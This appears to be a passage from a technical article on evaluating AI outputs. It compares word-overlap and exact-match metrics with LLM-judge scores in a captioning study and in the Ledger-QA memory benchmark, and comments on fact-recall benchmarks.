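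The rankings by word overlap and by the judge were almost uncorrelated (Spearman −0.018). Qwen3.5-4B ranked last by word overlap, at 0.31, and first by the judge, at 0.88. Its captions were about seven times as long as those of InternVL3.5-4B but contained only 1.35 times as many claims. Much of the extra text was commentary such as "identify the main subject", whose unmatched words lowered the word-overlap score but did not affect the judge's score. Leavitt and colleagues checked 200 of the judge's decisions against the images and found few errors, which supports the judge's ranking.

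Fact recall would not fail in this way, because extra text can raise lexical recall but never lower it. Word overlap would therefore tend to reward the long captions that it penalized here.

The other study concerns short answers. *Learning to Remember* (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that store information from long conversations. To answer the questions in its Ledger-QA benchmark, a system must add up or otherwise combine purchases that a user mentioned over many sessions. DeepSeek-V3.2 judged the answers.

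| System | Judge | Exact match | ROUGE-L | Reference string found in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemAgent | 40.5% | 19.3% | 23.6% | 42.5% |
| UMA-Generalist | 38.2% | 34.4% | 36.2% | 43.4% |

MemAgent scored 2.3 points higher than UMA-Generalist with the judge but 15 points lower on exact match. Searching for the reference string inside the answer almost closes the exact-match gap, so much of MemAgent's deficit there probably comes from extra words or formatting around correct answers. Its lead with the judge is small, and the reversal alone doesn't show which system was more accurate.

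Earlier experiments on fact recall provide only partial comparisons. The LongRecall study used answers from a single model for each set of questions, so it could not test whether a ranking of models would change. POURPRE ranked older systems that mostly copied their text. GAMUT would suit an up-to-date comparison because many of its checks name a species, an ingredient or a date, which a program could search for in the same answers the judges scored.
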